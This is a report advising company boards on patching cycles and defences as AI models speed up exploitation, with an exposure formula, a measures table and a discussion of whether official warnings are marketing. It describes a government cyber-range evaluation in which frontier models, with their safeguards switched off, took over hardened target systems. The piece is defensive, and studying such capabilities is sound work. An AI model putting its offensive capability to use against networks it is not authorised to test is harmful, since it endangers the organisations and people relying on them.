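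Suppose a manufacturer installs software updates (patches) every 30 days. A patch closes a flaw, but publishing it also shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can use it against the manufacturer until the patch is installed. On ExploitBench, Astra did very well at turning known flaws into attacks, so a more capable open model would probably first hurt the manufacturer through flaws it hasn't yet patched.

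If patches come out at random times, the wait until the next round of updates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 days. Let T be the length of the cycle and t the number of days attackers need to build a working attack after the patch appears. The company is exposed only for the part of the wait that is longer than t. When t is less than T, the average exposure for each flaw is

(T − t)² ÷ 2T.

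| Time attackers need | 30-day cycle | 7-day cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 1.7 days | None |
| 7 days | 8.8 days | None |
| 1 day | 14.0 days | 2.6 days |

When attackers needed 20 days, monthly patching was tolerable. If they need one day, the manufacturer's average exposure rises more than eightfold although it has changed nothing. Moving to a weekly cycle would remove about four-fifths of that. (The times are invented, and nobody has published reliable figures for how long attackers with open models take. The Five Eyes agencies do say that AI is shortening the time.)

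If the manufacturer's board met on 1 December, the day of the NCSC's warning, it had 33 days until the start of the January-to-April range and 123 days until the end. That is enough time for one patching cycle in the worst case and four in the best, so the board should do the most useful things in the first cycle.

| Measure | When | Reason, or evidence to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| List every internet-facing system and its owner, and disconnect those that needn't be online | First cycle | Works whichever model attackers use |
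| Replace default passwords and protect administrators' accounts | First cycle | Current attacks exploit these weaknesses |
| Create an emergency route for serious flaws in internet-facing systems | First cycle | Avoids the wait for the next monthly round |
| Move all other updates for those systems to a weekly cycle | By April | Cuts exposure, once staff have practised reversing a bad update |
| Practise restoring critical systems from backups | By April | Also helps against zero-days, which have no patch |
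| Update internal systems every day | Wait | Signs that intruders are moving between internal machines |
| Replace old factory equipment that is already isolated | Wait | A scan that finds a connection nobody knew about |
| Buy an AI-based defence product | Wait | More alerts than staff can investigate |

The first five measures are worthwhile whatever the forecast. If no open model matches Astra until July, the manufacturer will have disconnected some systems and changed some passwords a few months early, at little cost. If one arrives in January, or if attackers succeed with the models they already have, these protections will be in place when the manufacturer needs them. Faster patching alone would be a poor plan because it doesn't protect against a leaked password.

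The last three could do harm or waste a lot of money if the threat doesn't materialise. The Bank of England has warned that frequent updates carry a risk of disruption, and a bad update that stops a production line or a hospital's scanners can be as damaging as a minor attack. The NCSC expects AI-based defence to become the best answer eventually, but says such programmes will take time to mature. A bank has less freedom here than a manufacturer because the joint statement in May told financial firms to consider these defences now.

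This plan's weekly cycle is too slow to meet the NCSC's advice. Haigh asked organisations to deal with flaws in connected systems within hours, so serious flaws have to go through the emergency route. Staff needn't always install the patch immediately, because they can sometimes block access to the affected system until they have tested the update.

Waiting makes sense only if the company would notice the evidence it is waiting for. The NCSC recommends placing "honeytokens", such as a fake password or file, where no legitimate user would go. Anyone who uses or opens one is probably an intruder. Honeytokens are cheap, and a board that decides to wait should have them in place first.

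### The charge that the warnings are marketing

A sceptical director could reasonably suspect that a company is advertising its product's power when it calls the product dangerous. OpenAI restricts its most capable cyber features to approved customers, which makes them sound more desirable. The security companies that comment on official warnings also have something to sell. For example, Professional Security reports a survey by CybaVerse, a security firm, in which 68 per cent of security professionals feared that their organisations couldn't keep up with more patching.

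The suspicion about developers' motives is fair, but it doesn't explain the results of tests they didn't run. AISI, which sells no models, worked with the US security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a hard new cyber range with no planned attack route. The NCSC helped review its security design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected the range to remain useful for several months, according to TRT Haber, but the new models beat it at the first attempt.

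Officials have interests too. The government's latest Budget gave another £500 million to a group of projects that includes testing frontier AI, and alarming results help to justify such spending. AISI also depends on developers for access to their models. But it published a long list of reasons not to read too much into its own result, which organisations promoting themselves don't usually do.

The limitations of AISI's test matter to directors. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was also off, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Haigh warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.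 Headlines can also mislead. TRT Haber describes a success that took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost $50, but the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The accusation of marketing is therefore a weak objection to the claim that these models can attack well-protected networks, but a much stronger one to anyone who uses that claim to sell a particular product. Neither NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) nor the ministers' letter requires a board to buy anything from an AI developer.

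AISI cautions that Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no people watching for intruders. This caveat may be less comforting than it sounds, because many companies also have nobody watching at night, and 15.4 hours fits between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m.
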